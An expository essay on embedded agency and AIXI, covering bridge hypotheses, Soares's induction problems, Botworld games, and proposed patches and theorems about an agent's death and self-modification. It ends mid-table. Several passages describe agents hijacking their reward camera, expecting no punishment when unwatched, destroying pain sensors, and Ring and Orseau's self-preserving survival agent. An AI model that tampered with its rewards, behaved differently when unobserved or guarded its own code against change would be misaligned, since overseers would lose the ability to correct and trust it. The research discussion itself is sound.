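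Bensinger (2014) agrees in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that bridge hypotheses are awkward. Permanently separating them from physical hypotheses is risky, because designers may penalize one kind too much or too little. A framework that works for one kind of brain may also fail when the agent expands its visual cortex onto new hardware.

Bensinger still thinks the agent needs bridge hypotheses, because data and beliefs have different functions. The agent updates its beliefs in response to its data. If Cai had only data, it would see colours without remembering or expecting anything. If it had only beliefs, they would never change. If it had both but no bridge, it would collect data but couldn't use them to update its beliefs. Bensinger adds that a single physical world doesn't require a single kind of representation.

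The only possible exception he knew of was updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a complete policy instead of revising its beliefs as data come in. He said he did not understand it well enough to know whether it solved the problem.

*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* does not fully answer the objection. If a program prints colours, its predictions are already in the same form as the data, so Cai can compare the two directly. Solomonoff's predictor works this way, and its defenders say the program already contains any rule for picking out the agent's observations.

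The better reason for a separate bridge is that agents need to pursue goals as well as predict. Suppose Cai's goal is to have as many grey tiles as possible. At step 3 the northern tile counts towards the goal under B but not under A. To work this out, Cai has to know which part of each hypothesis describes the tiles and which part describes how they look. A program that mixes the two together may predict the colours perfectly and still not help Cai count the grey tiles.

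In a comment on his post, Bensinger says that a complete bridge hypothesis for an agent that can be destroyed would also include the physical conditions under which the agent has no observations. The agent can't learn these conditions from its own death, so it has to get them right beforehand.

### Soares's induction problem

Bensinger describes what an embedded agent's beliefs should look like. Soares starts from the score that Solomonoff's problem gives to every predictor. In an environment M, let M_t be the bit that arrives at time t, and let A_t be the probability that predictor A gave to a 1. The score of A in that environment is

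S_M(A) = Σ_t [M_t · log A_t + (1 − M_t) · log(1 − A_t)].

Only one of the two terms counts at each step, and it is the logarithm of the probability that A gave to the bit that arrived. A perfect prediction scores 0 and anything less scores below 0. The overall score weights each environment by simplicity:

SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S_M(A), where ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits.

Suppose there are only two environments, a 4-bit program whose output starts with 10 and a 6-bit program whose output starts with 11, weighted 1/16 and 1/64. With base-2 logarithms, a predictor that always gives each bit probability 1/2 loses 1 point per bit, so its weighted score over the first two bits is −2/16 − 2/64, or about −0.156. Another predictor gives probability 1/2 for the first bit, then 4/5 to a 0 because the shorter program has four times the weight. It does better, scoring −1.32/16 − 3.32/64, or about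 −0.135.

An embedded agent needs its own answers to three questions that Solomonoff settled.

| Part of the problem | Solomonoff's answer | What an embedded agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which environments count | Every program that prints bits | Every possible world that runs the agent's algorithm |
| What weight each gets | 2^(−length) | A preference for simplicity among those worlds |
| How to score the agent | The logarithm of the probability it gave to each bit that arrived | A measure that works when the agent and the world can alter each other |

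**Environments.** Soares suggests scoring the agent only on programs that embed its algorithm, but nobody had a good definition of "embed". A definition that only requires a world's physical states to match the algorithm's steps under some translation has the same problem as free bridges, because a complicated enough translation can find any algorithm in a rock. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, later proposed a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about computations and physical states and determines, roughly, which computations the physical world runs.

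The set of environments also has to include the real world. Known physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physics looked Newtonian a few centuries ago, and today's theories could also turn out to be wrong. Soares wants a set that would still contain reality if they did, because an agent meant to surpass its programmers' science shouldn't be limited by it.

A solution would have to specify how to weight the possible realities. Solomonoff could measure simplicity by program length because all his environments were programs. If the set of possible realities includes more than programs, it isn't obvious what should replace program length.

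It is also unclear how an agent's own existence should affect its beliefs. Suppose there are three possible worlds, of 10, 12 and 13 bits, and only the last two contain the agent. Leaving out the first and rescaling gives the 12-bit world a probability of 2/3 and the 13-bit world 1/3. But if the 13-bit world contains four copies of the agent, the 12-bit world contains one, and each copy counts separately, the probabilities switch to 1/3 and 2/3. Soares thought that a proper formal statement of the problem would probably clarify questions like this.

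A solution would have to specify how to score an embedded agent, which, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, can affect what it predicts. Soares asks whether the agent should score better for building new sensors, or for changing its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Under Solomonoff's rule, an agent that covered its camera would get an excellent score for predicting that every frame will be black, even though it would learn nothing about the world.

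*Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had already proposed a formal model that places the agent inside its environment. But Soares notes that its definition requires the designers to supply a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about the environment. The definition therefore offers little help in choosing the distribution a learning agent should start from.

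### Soares's interaction problem

Real agents act as well as predict, so Soares poses a second problem about action. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed a general measure of intelligence in 2007 that has the same form as Solomonoff's score:

LH(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) · R_M(A), where R_M(A) is the total reward that agent A receives in environment M.

AIXI is close to the ideal agent by this measure, but it relies on Hutter's clean boundary between agent and environment. Without that boundary, someone first has to identify the agent in the world and then specify which other actions it could have taken.

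The measure also rewards an agent for what it sees, whatever is really happening. Soares describes an agent that gets rewards only when its video feed shows smiling human faces. An agent that scored highly would probably take control of the feed, perhaps by putting a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera. A score for embedded agents would have to depend on the state of the world itself, which also requires ontology identification, or finding the things a goal refers to within a description of the world.

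### The heating-up game

Soares's Heating Up game shows how fixed channels can mislead an agent that is in no danger. The game has a box of ten prizes and a thermometer. The agent gets 1 for taking a single prize and 10 for cracking the box, but it gets 0 for either if its computing has made it too hot.

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, does an enormous amount of computing in every cycle, whichever action it chooses. If that is enough to set off the thermometer, it gets 0 whether it takes one prize or tries to take ten. It would learn to predict, correctly, that both actions yield 0. But a tiny program that took one prize with almost no computing would get 1. AIXItl can't discover this, because computing less isn't one of its available actions.

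Whether an agent could win all ten prizes depends on its hardware. A machine with good cooling might crack the box without getting too hot.

The commenter benjyhirsch objected that extra sensors could supply these facts. Designers could put thermometers on the computer and add their readings to the agent's observations. The agent could then learn which actions usually come before a rise in temperature, as it would learn anything else about its environment. If it took over more cameras and microphones, it could learn about those the same way.

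Soares agreed that an agent with a high Legg-Hutter score might succeed if it had a channel for heat. But he thought AIXItl would almost certainly fail, because it can't consider limiting its computation for a few steps. He also said there was no reason to expect other high-scoring agents to succeed, since the measure doesn't test for this. Putting such an agent into the game breaks an assumption behind the proof that it behaves well.

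Soares is right that a sensor alone isn't enough, since an agent that knows it is hot still needs some way to cool down. Designers could make switching to a low-power mode one of the agent's actions. An ordinary environment program could then represent the link between that action and the temperature, which would solve this particular game. But the designers would have to anticipate heat, electrical noise, power use and every other way in which computing affects the world. Soares's main complaint was that nobody could yet define a measure for checking whether they had covered everything.

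Another commenter, Pentashagon, suggested removing the output channel. The agent would run on a computer whose workings had side effects, and it would have to choose its computations for those effects. Soares replied that AIXI without actions is just a Solomonoff predictor. It would update its hypotheses every turn and do nothing about the side effects, because the algorithm has no part that manages them. He did think the setup was a good way to study the problem, and very close to Orseau and Ring's. But someone would still have to choose the distribution of environments on which to judge the agent.

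### When other machines can read the agent's code

Heat reveals only a little about what an agent is doing. In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares describes a game in Botworld, a simulated grid world, in which another machine reads the agent's program directly. Two robots, Rob and Omega, start in the left and right cells, with cargo worth $1 and $100 respectively. After five steps, the player scores the value of everything robots in the left cell are carrying.

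Omega will happily swap its $100 cargo for Rob's $1 cargo, but only if it is sure that Rob will keep the bargain. It is too simple to simulate Rob's whole program. It therefore looks at the first eight of Rob's registers, the memory slots that hold Rob's program and data, and checks that they clearly commit Rob to dropping its cargo on the next step and doing nothing else. To win, Rob has to do five things:

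1. Move into Omega's cell.
2. Rewrite its first eight registers so that they show the commitment, with the rest of its plan stored elsewhere.
3. Drop its cargo while Omega does the same.
4. Pick up the $100 cargo.
5. Return to the left cell.

A short program written for this game wins every time, but AIXItl never does. It controls only what goes into Rob's output register, and it runs the same program at every step. Soares lets it play repeatedly and be arbitrarily large, but it still can't make the trade, even by accident. Hutter had presented AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and program length, but this game is a counterexample when AIXItl is part of the world.

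An AIXItl outside Botworld could win by choosing which program to install on Rob. Soares accepts this and says it is his point, because any agent that people build will be inside the world. He admits that one can always design a game that punishes a particular agent. But he thinks this game is fair, since Rob can read Omega's code and a sufficiently rational agent should be able to work out what Omega wants.

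He also considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own program. The result might stop being AIXItl after the first step, in which case Hutter's proofs would not apply, and it might not keep a model of its environment. One commenter proposed a safer arrangement, in which AIXItl writes a temporary program and the robot runs it, then restores AIXItl from a backup. This would let a machine running AIXItl rewrite itself, though the commenter conceded that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die and would have no control over the backup.

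Soares gives a second, more realistic version of the heating game. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Rob can exploit only after a heavy computation, so a suspicious Omega might defect whenever Rob heats up. Rob should then cooperate without heavy computation and get 2, but AIXItl can't stop computing, so it gets 1.

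A commenter noticed that Rob might do better by running hot all the time, so that Omega could learn nothing from its temperature. Suppose Rob cooperates 60% of the time. Omega expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate. Rob then averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, which is more than it gets by staying cool. Soares agreed that this could work against some versions of Omega. The strategy fails if Omega has committed to punishing heat. He thought an ideal agent should be able to recognise such a commitment and adapt.

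Someone else pointed out that humans would fail these games too, because people can't rewrite their brains or stop them giving off heat. Soares answered that human limits are no reason to accept the same limits in an ideal. That is fair if the question is whether AIXI is the right ideal, which is all he claimed to be discussing. But the games are much weaker evidence on whether AIXI lacks an ability to learn that humans have. Rob fails partly because of how its designers connected AIXItl to its body, and a badly connected human mind would fail as well.

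The games also don't provide a general proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof of that claim and couldn't find one. He then investigated the question himself, and in 2025 Wyeth and Hutter reported both positive and negative results.

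## Patches that leave the agent's dualistic beliefs in place

A *patch* is a change to an agent's rewards, training or prior that aims at the right behaviour without a new theory of induction. If a patch kept AIXI from dropping anvils on its own hardware, designers could put off the theory, at least for that danger. In Bensinger's mock dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a defender of AIXI called Xia proposes one patch after another, and a character who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky objects to each. The dialogue still leaves room for a patch, since it ends by placing "this problem, or some simple hack for it" at the root of work on Friendly optimisation processes.

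### The case that simple patches are enough

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts, and one of them rejected most of the criticism. This specialist imagines AIXI running on a chip inside a robot. Critics say that this AIXI cannot represent its own death, because it always expects another percept. The specialist answers that receiving nothing is no different in practice from receiving the same empty percept forever, such as a black image with the worst possible reward. A short routine can print that percept endlessly, so AIXI already considers programs that do this after an anvil crushes the robot. Because AIXI chooses between actions by comparing rewards, these programs give it the same reason to avoid the anvil that a belief in death would.

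AIXI might still drop the anvil before it has learned what anvils do. But any learner may fail to foresee a danger it has never met, and the specialist points out that knowing its own algorithm would not help. Neither AIXI nor people can fully understand their own workings, but both can learn how their observations depend on their past actions and observations.

The specialist treats hardware damage the same way. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards a fault gives action 1 the effect of action 2, so AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm and sees the right one move. A program that swaps the two actions from that cycle on is another environment, and AIXI has a hypothesis for it. The same goes for any fault that changes the agent's actions in a computable way.

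This defence answers the most literal form of the charge, since AIXI does have hypotheses with the practical consequences of death. But most of the argument about patches is about how much weight those hypotheses would have before the anvil falls, which the defence doesn't establish.

### Pain and graded punishment

Xia first proposes lowering AIXI's reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and raising the reward as the robot backs away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI would learn to avoid whatever comes before a drop in reward, without needing to know that the danger is death.

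Bensinger objects that some dangers come without warning. Designers can punish a robot built to cure cancer for going anywhere near a cliff, but a robot built to rescue climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal and a general fear of cliffs is no use.

A small punishment may also fail to deter AIXI when it sees some chance of a large reward. Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per cycle, could earn at most 1, and has 1,000 cycles left. It gives a probability of 1% to a hypothesis that it would earn 1 per cycle at the foot of the cliff, and otherwise expects to keep earning 0.5. Jumping then has an expected gain of 0.01 × 500 = 5, so an expected punishment of 1 for going over the edge would not deter it. To deter AIXI however likely it thinks the higher reward is, the designers would need a punishment of about 500, the most it could gain by jumping. Bensinger accepts that a fear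 of this size might work, but he expects it to dominate everything else the agent does.

One reader of the dialogue asked where the treasure hypothesis came from. A program that puts treasure at the bottom of a cliff is longer than one that doesn't. If the treasure adds 20 bits, the longer program's starting weight is about a millionth of the plain program's. The expected gain then falls to about 0.0005, which a punishment of 1 far outweighs. Bensinger's example needs some evidence for the treasure, or some reason why a short program would predict it.

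His objection about the source of the punishment is harder to answer. AIXI is very good at prediction, so it will notice that a person's hand moves towards a button just before each punishment, and it will correctly infer that there is no punishment when nobody is watching. It will therefore expect no punishment at an unsupervised cliff, and it has learned nothing else that would keep it away from the edge. For the same reason, AIXI learns only what its programmers believe to be deadly. If it expects them to overlook some exotic threat, it will expect no punishment for approaching that threat.

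Designers could wire pain sensors into the robot's body so that nobody has to press a button to deliver rewards. A sensor can send a low reward whenever a limb overheats, long before the agent understands the signal, and the designers don't have to define "the agent's body" in the agent's own terms. But an agent that predicts accurately could still work out that smashing the sensor stops the low rewards, so the designers would also have to protect the sensor from the agent.

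### A supervised childhood

The second patch is a long period of training in a controlled setting. Xia would put AIXI through many barely safe hardware changes, such as holding a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. In time AIXI would build an accurate model of its hardware, and the programmers would then release it.

The anonymous specialist compares this to raising a child. Adults use punishment and occasional deception to keep children from dangerous experiments, and programmers could do the same with AIXI. AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually do nearly as well as possible in every environment. The specialist calls this a blessing, because AIXI might permanently settle on a view of the world that fits everything it sees, even if that view would fail in situations it never enters. AIXI also explores no more than is strictly rational, which may make it easier to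 raise than a teenager. An "optimistic" variant, which explores more, would be much harder to control, while a "pessimistic" one might be very easy to control but would have to be pushed to do anything at all. The specialist concedes that keeping control over long periods might be very hard in practice.

Bensinger doubts that such lessons would lead AIXI to the right conclusion. AIXI may predict exactly what a scanner pointed at its memory will report, and still calculate its future actions as if an undamaged AIXI will choose them. In the comments under *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares said he thought AIXItl might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its own inferences, but wouldn't pay a penny to shield those chips from cosmic rays, because it calculates as if its inferences will continue correctly whatever happens to the chips. It might learn to avoid the rays if every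 flipped bit happened to be followed by lower rewards, but Soares did not think designers should rely on that.

His opponent in that exchange replied that AIXI's hypotheses include simulations of a robot that behaves almost exactly as AIXI does. If AIXI is a robot in a room, these simulations will predict well and gain weight. They will keep simulating the room after the robot is destroyed, but the commenter found this no more mysterious than a person predicting events after their own funeral.

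Both are partly right. AIXI can learn that a certain machine in the room moves whenever it acts, and that damage to the machine changes what happens next, but it can't treat the machine as the source of its choices. Training could therefore teach it the effects of the faults it has met and of similar ones. A later version of AIXI, which recomputes the actions it would have chosen in the past, learns more from this kind of training. For ordinary dangers this may well be enough, since Solomonoff induction generalises very well. In a longer version of the dialogue, Xia says that after meeting eight deadly things that hurt on approach, AIXI would predict the ninth.

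Xia hopes to teach self-improvement in the same way, by rewarding AIXI whenever it changes its hardware in a way that looks like an upgrade. Bensinger replies that AIXI would only learn which changes persuade people to press the reward button. It could not work out for itself that a faster processor leads to better decisions, so its trainers' judgement would limit its upgrades.

### Editing the prior

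Xia next asks whether reaching AIXI's horizon, beyond which it ignores rewards, is equivalent to dying. It isn't, because the programmers fix the horizon in advance, while an accident can happen at any time. Xia therefore proposes deleting every hypothesis in which rewards above the minimum continue after a sequence of percepts that a programmer would recognise as a sure sign of death. The deleted hypotheses' weight would be redistributed among the rest.

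Bensinger objects that nobody can write the rule. Deleting all programs that give rewards after a certain clock tick is easy but useless. It would be very useful to delete the programs that give rewards after any sign of death, but someone would have to specify which webcam images count as signs. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible images, or about 10^30. A trained image classifier could replace a handwritten list of these images, but the patch would then fail wherever the classifier failed.

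Deleting hypotheses can also leave AIXI with no way to choose an action. Suppose the robot slips at the edge of a cliff, sees the sign of death, lands on a ledge and earns a reward of 0.5 on the next cycle. All the hypotheses that allowed for this have been deleted, and the reward rules out the rest, so AIXI has none left. Reducing the weight of the unwanted hypotheses would be safer than deleting them.

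*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses what it calls a *dogmatic prior* to prove that reduced weights can have a very strong effect. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that still gives some weight to every environment AIXI considers, but under which AIXI expects to go to "hell" (a reward of 0 forever) if it ever departs from that policy. If the prior puts the chance of hell at 99%, departing can be worth at most 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 per cycle on average, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 per cycle from it. Because AIXI never departs, it never finds out that there is no hell.

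The theorem partly supports Xia by showing that a false fear can permanently control an ideal learner. But to use it, the designers would need a policy that already behaves safely in every situation, and they could simply run that policy instead. The paper presents the dogmatic prior as a fault in AIXI, because AIXI's behaviour can depend this heavily on an arbitrary choice of starting weights.

Xia's strangest patch gives AIXI a false memory. The programmers would start it in a simulated hell and then move it to its body, which would give it evidence of a terrible "before-life". AIXI might expect to return there if it lost the body.

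Bensinger replies that Xia's proposal has a problem whether the fear is strong or mild. If the fear is so strong that AIXI never tests it, it may spread to other things, because the shortest program that produces both ordinary physics and a hell may differ from ordinary physics in unexpected ways. If the fear is mild enough for AIXI to test, AIXI will eventually learn that people kept it in an unpleasant simulation for a while and that this had nothing to do with anvils. The dogmatic prior shows that a fear can survive because it is never tested, so the second problem is avoidable in principle. But designers who choose a dogmatic prior specify exactly which acts lead to hell, whereas a false memory leaves AIXI to work out what sent it there and what might send it back.

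### DEATH symbols and halting programs

The last patch adds hypotheses instead of removing them. Xia would let AIXI's programs print a third symbol, 2, meaning DEATH, and would exclude any program that prints a different symbol after a 2. Alternatively, the designers could allow programs that halt. Either change is easy to define exactly, and neither gives AIXI a false belief.

The problem is that these programs get little prior weight. Suppose program N accounts for everything AIXI has seen and then continues in the same style. Program E does the same, except that its output ends when an anvil hits a certain computer. E must also describe the anvil, the computer and the ending. If this takes 20 extra bits, the prior odds of E against N are 2^(−20), or 1 to 1,048,576.

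A one-in-a-million chance of an ending has little influence on what AIXI does. If AIXI earns a reward of 0.5 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left, it has 500 to lose, so its expected loss from that risk is about 0.0005. Any experiment with an expected gain above that loss would be worth trying. N and E make the same predictions up to the anvil, so the odds between them stay the same however long AIXI lives.

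The same arithmetic doesn't mean that AIXI will drop the anvil, however. A program that predicts treasure, a reward of 1 per cycle after the anvil drops, needs extra bits too. If it is also 20 bits longer than N, the possible gain of 500 cancels the possible loss of 500. An AIXI that already receives 0.9 per cycle has 900 to lose and only 100 to gain, so it leaves the anvil alone. At 0.1 per cycle these amounts are reversed, and it drops the anvil. Its safety therefore depends on its current reward and on the exact lengths of some very strange programs. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that AIXI would destroy itself, but an engineer still wouldn't want to rely on those conditions.

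Xia objects that Solomonoff induction sometimes predicts an ending. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the leading predictions should be 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger grants this, but says that a robot's life before it reaches a cliff won't look like a countdown. It will be long and varied, and every stretch of zeros and every punishment in it will have ended. He compares the robot to a person who gets burned and cut in unlikely ways one morning while trying to make toast, but who still wouldn't conclude that another attempt will end the universe.

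Some evidence could close a gap of 20 bits. Each observation that is twice as likely under E as under N closes it by one bit, so twenty of them make the odds even. Suppose the programmers unplug a camera and its picture goes black, then disconnect a microphone and the sound stops. A program with the general rule that broken parts stop delivering data predicts all of this. A program without the rule has to describe each failure separately, which takes perhaps 5 bits each time. Four such tests close the gap, and a fifth puts the general rule ahead. The rule might then cover the central computer without any extra bits, whereas a program that made an exception for the central computer would need more bits to specify it.

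A commenter on the dialogue proposed a version of this in which AIXI runs on several machines in different places. When one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there, and it could reasonably expect that losing all of them would leave it unable to see or act anywhere.

Bensinger expects this to fail. He thinks that for every program with a sensible view of the agent's hardware, there is a simpler one that fits the same past but predicts a different future. He compares this to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but still believe that complete destruction frees it. Neither side has calculated the lengths of the programs, so the question is open. Bensinger's argument does favour the specialist's version of death over Xia's, though, because AIXI can see a picture go black and stay black for an hour, and can learn from it, but it can never observe a halt.

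Soares described his own doubts about Solomonoff induction as a "priors problem". He accepted updating on evidence by Bayes's rule but questioned whether program length gives the right starting weights.

### Death as missing probability

The standard definition of AIXI may already allow for death. Some programs run forever without printing the next percept. Suppose that 70% of the surviving weight belongs to programs that print percept A next, 20% to programs that print B, and 10% to programs that print nothing more. The probabilities of A and B then add up to 0.9. The predictor in Solomonoff's four-step method divides both by 0.9 so that they add up to 1. AIXI as usually defined leaves them unchanged, and mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a *semimeasure*.

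Suppose an agent's probabilities for its next percept add up to only 90%. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 10% as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If no percept arrives, the policy has nothing to respond to, and the cycle of actions and percepts stops.

They prove that this is equivalent to a second model of death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept with a reward of 0 forever. Each policy has the same value under both models. The specialist's endless black image and a real end to experience therefore lead to the same behaviour if the black image carries a reward of exactly 0. The agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death for this to hold. So critics who say that AIXI's hypothesis space lacks terminating experiences are wrong about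 the version that keeps the missing probability.

Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent prefers, but here it does, because the value of 0 is fixed. Suppose an agent with ten cycles left can either stay alive and receive a reward of 0.6 per cycle or die at once, and the designers then subtract 1 from every reward.

| Choice | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Rewards between −1 and 0 |
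|---|---|---|
| Stay alive for ten cycles | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |

The agent lives under the first reward range and prefers to die under the second. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

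Xia's punishments could therefore backfire. A designer who teaches fear with large negative rewards may give the agent a reason to end its life, because death has a reward of 0, which is higher than the reward for pain. On this reading, it would be safer to punish an agent by lowering a positive reward. Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect could serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem.

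Less reassuringly, Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows shrinks to zero, even if the danger is real. Only the agent's own death could count as evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. For example, suppose an agent's true environment kills it with probability 10% on each cycle, and the agent compares this risky hypothesis with a safe one that is otherwise identical. The risky hypothesis gives each survival a probability of 0.9 and the safe one gives it 1, so every cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of risky against safe by 0.9. If the odds start even, they fall to about 0.35 after ten cycles and to about 0.01 after 44. The agent is then nearly sure that it is safe, although the danger on the next cycle is still 10%.

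AIXI may still believe that actions it hasn't tried are dangerous. If one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI can go on believing that the jump is fatal, because the hypotheses that it is fatal and that it is safe make the same predictions as long as AIXI doesn't jump. It gives up such beliefs only by taking risks and surviving them.

None of this shows that the missing probability appears in situations that would destroy the agent, such as an anvil falling on it. The programs that stop producing output do so because of how they compute, and nothing ties this to physical damage. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about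 what comes next.

One of their examples shows how much the interpretation matters. On each cycle, an agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

- Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
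- Always choosing 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3 if the missing probability means death. The agent should play safe.
- If the missing probability means ignorance, a cautious agent can assume the worst percepts that are possible. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so it assumes 1 per cycle from then on. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst that can happen is then as bad as death. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance has to mean expecting the worst, and they mention a third option, which is to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. That would remove this form of death from the agent's beliefs. Work on AIXI still uses the death reading. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, a semimeasure can describe a world that may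 end, and the rewards an agent would have received after its death add nothing to the value of a policy.

### The comparison with humans

Both sides cite human behavior as evidence. Bensinger argues that a better way of reasoning must exist because people don't drop anvils on their own heads. Hutter has long maintained that AIXI wouldn't either, since people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly managed fine.

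But people have had a lot of help from pain and parents, the first two patches on Xia's list. One parent who read Bensinger's dialogue said that without constant watching, his children would have been maimed or killed by exactly this kind of mistake. In a later online discussion, a commenter pointed to people who can't feel pain. Some of them blind themselves by poking at their eyes, or die jumping off a roof to impress their friends. Others walk on an injured foot until they lose the leg to infection. They can know as well as anyone that they have bodies and will die, so this knowledge doesn't seem to be what keeps most people safe from day to day.

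Another participant suggested that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because baptism followed by a quick death looked like a sure way to heaven. If that is right, believers in an afterlife also needed a patch, one much like the threat of hell.

This evidence favours the defenders on everyday survival. Bensinger's best reply concerns new situations. If he wondered what an unfamiliar drug would do to him, he could study its effects on other people, mice or simulated brains and apply the results to himself, because he regards himself as one mind among many. He says AIXI can't do this, and that if two identical AIXIs met, neither would draw conclusions about its own computations from watching the other.

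A critic of the dialogue replied that no agent can simulate itself perfectly, and that a world where other agents resemble oneself takes fewer bits to describe than one where they are completely alien. The second point may hold for a rough likeness in behaviour, but nothing in AIXI's formula lets it conclude, after seeing its twin's choices go wrong, that its own could go wrong in the same way. Humans draw that conclusion easily, even those who believe in souls. The human case therefore suggests that patches can do much to keep an agent alive, but it is poor evidence that an agent needs nothing else, because humans also have a usable picture of themselves.

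### Fatal mistakes and changes to oneself

The anvil example combines two problems that defenders of AIXI accuse its critics of conflating: how to learn when a single mistake is fatal, and how to predict the effects of changing one's own reasoning. Each can occur without the other.

Fatal mistakes are a problem for every learner, including one with a perfect account of its own hardware. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run in any environment. To do so, an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, if the agent can't count on near-maximal rewards forever, every conceivable event either eventually happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. Since one such event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted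 that it can't destroy itself. This supports the specialist's view that AIXI is better off without the guarantee. It also explains the appeal of pain and a supervised childhood, which provide information about dangers that an agent can't safely collect for itself.

A self-modification can harm an agent without destroying it. An update that scrambles its memory, for example, may leave it running for years and making bad choices. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents whose code the environment can read and rewrite, while an outside device of unlimited speed runs whatever code is there. When such an agent evaluates a possible future, it assumes that the code it would have by then will choose its later actions. It would therefore take into account the bad choices that follow a memory-scrambling update and refuse it, whereas AIXI might install it.

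With that change to the formula, self-preservation no longer needs a special punishment. Ring and Orseau describe a *survival agent*, whose only aim is to keep its original code. They argue that in one simplified case the best possible reward-seeking agent behaves exactly the same way, because it can set its own reward to the maximum and only a rewrite of its code could stop it.

The survival agent can represent changes to itself, but it still has no good way to decide which risks are worth taking. In one environment, action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never chooses 0 again. If the action later became harmless, or the only way to learn something vital, the agent would never find out.

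Patches are therefore much more promising for the first problem than for the second. Rewards, training and edited priors can make an agent wary of things its designers know to be dangerous, but they give it little help in judging an untried change to its own reasoning. The anonymous specialist avoids this difficulty by assuming a chip that already computes AIXI exactly and so never needs an upgrade. Any machine that people could build would fall short of that, and would have to decide whether to change how it reasons.

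## Changes to AIXI that let it learn about its own hardware

Cole Wyeth thinks critics overstate AIXI's philosophical problems and that a theory of embedded agents should start from AIXI. He admits that nobody has a rigorous and fully satisfying theory, and he isn't sure the requirements are clear enough to have a single answer. But he expects fairly small changes to AIXI to work in practice, if the agent gets a little guidance early on and the limits of real computers are set aside. He also suspects that people in AI safety drop whole approaches too quickly when they see a philosophical flaw, because they enjoy inventing new theories.

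Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI would drop the anvil. They eventually found they had assumed different answers to a question that AIXI's definition leaves open.

### What AIXI does after an action it did not choose

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward. This determines what it does after any history the policy could produce, but not after a history containing an action AIXI would never have chosen. Such a history could arise if, for example, a magnet near its chip made the wrong arm move, a kind of disturbance Wyeth calls *action corruption*.

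The obvious extension has AIXI accept its record of past actions and choose the best next one. This version of AIXI learns nothing about its hardware from actions that the hardware corrupted. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game.

Wyeth's alternative, off-policy AIXI, ignores its record of actions. It keeps only its percepts and works out its choices again from the beginning:

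1. It calculates the action it would have chosen before receiving any percepts.
2. It combines that choice with the first percept it actually received, and calculates what it would have chosen next.
3. It continues in this way up to the present, then chooses its next action.

AIXI's recomputed choice for cycle t is a\*(e)_t = π(a\*(e)_{<t}, e_{<t}), where π is its policy and e_{<t} is the percepts it received before cycle t. If AIXI works out that it chose to move its left arm, but its camera showed the right arm moving, its hypotheses about the world have to explain the mismatch.

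Suppose AIXI controls a robot and chooses which of two arms to move in each of 20 rounds. In five of the rounds, engineers hold a harmless magnet next to its chip, and the other arm moves instead. A camera shows AIXI the arms and the magnet. Consider two of its programs:

- Program C predicts that AIXI's choices are always carried out.
- Program M predicts the same, except that the other arm moves whenever the magnet is next to the chip.

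Both programs assign a 1% chance to the camera showing the wrong arm. Program M is 20 bits longer than program C, so the odds of M against C start at 1 to 1,048,576. Each magnet round shifts the odds by a factor of 0.99/0.01 = 99 toward the program that predicts the right arm.

| Version of AIXI | 15 rounds without the magnet | 5 rounds with the magnet | Odds of M against C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
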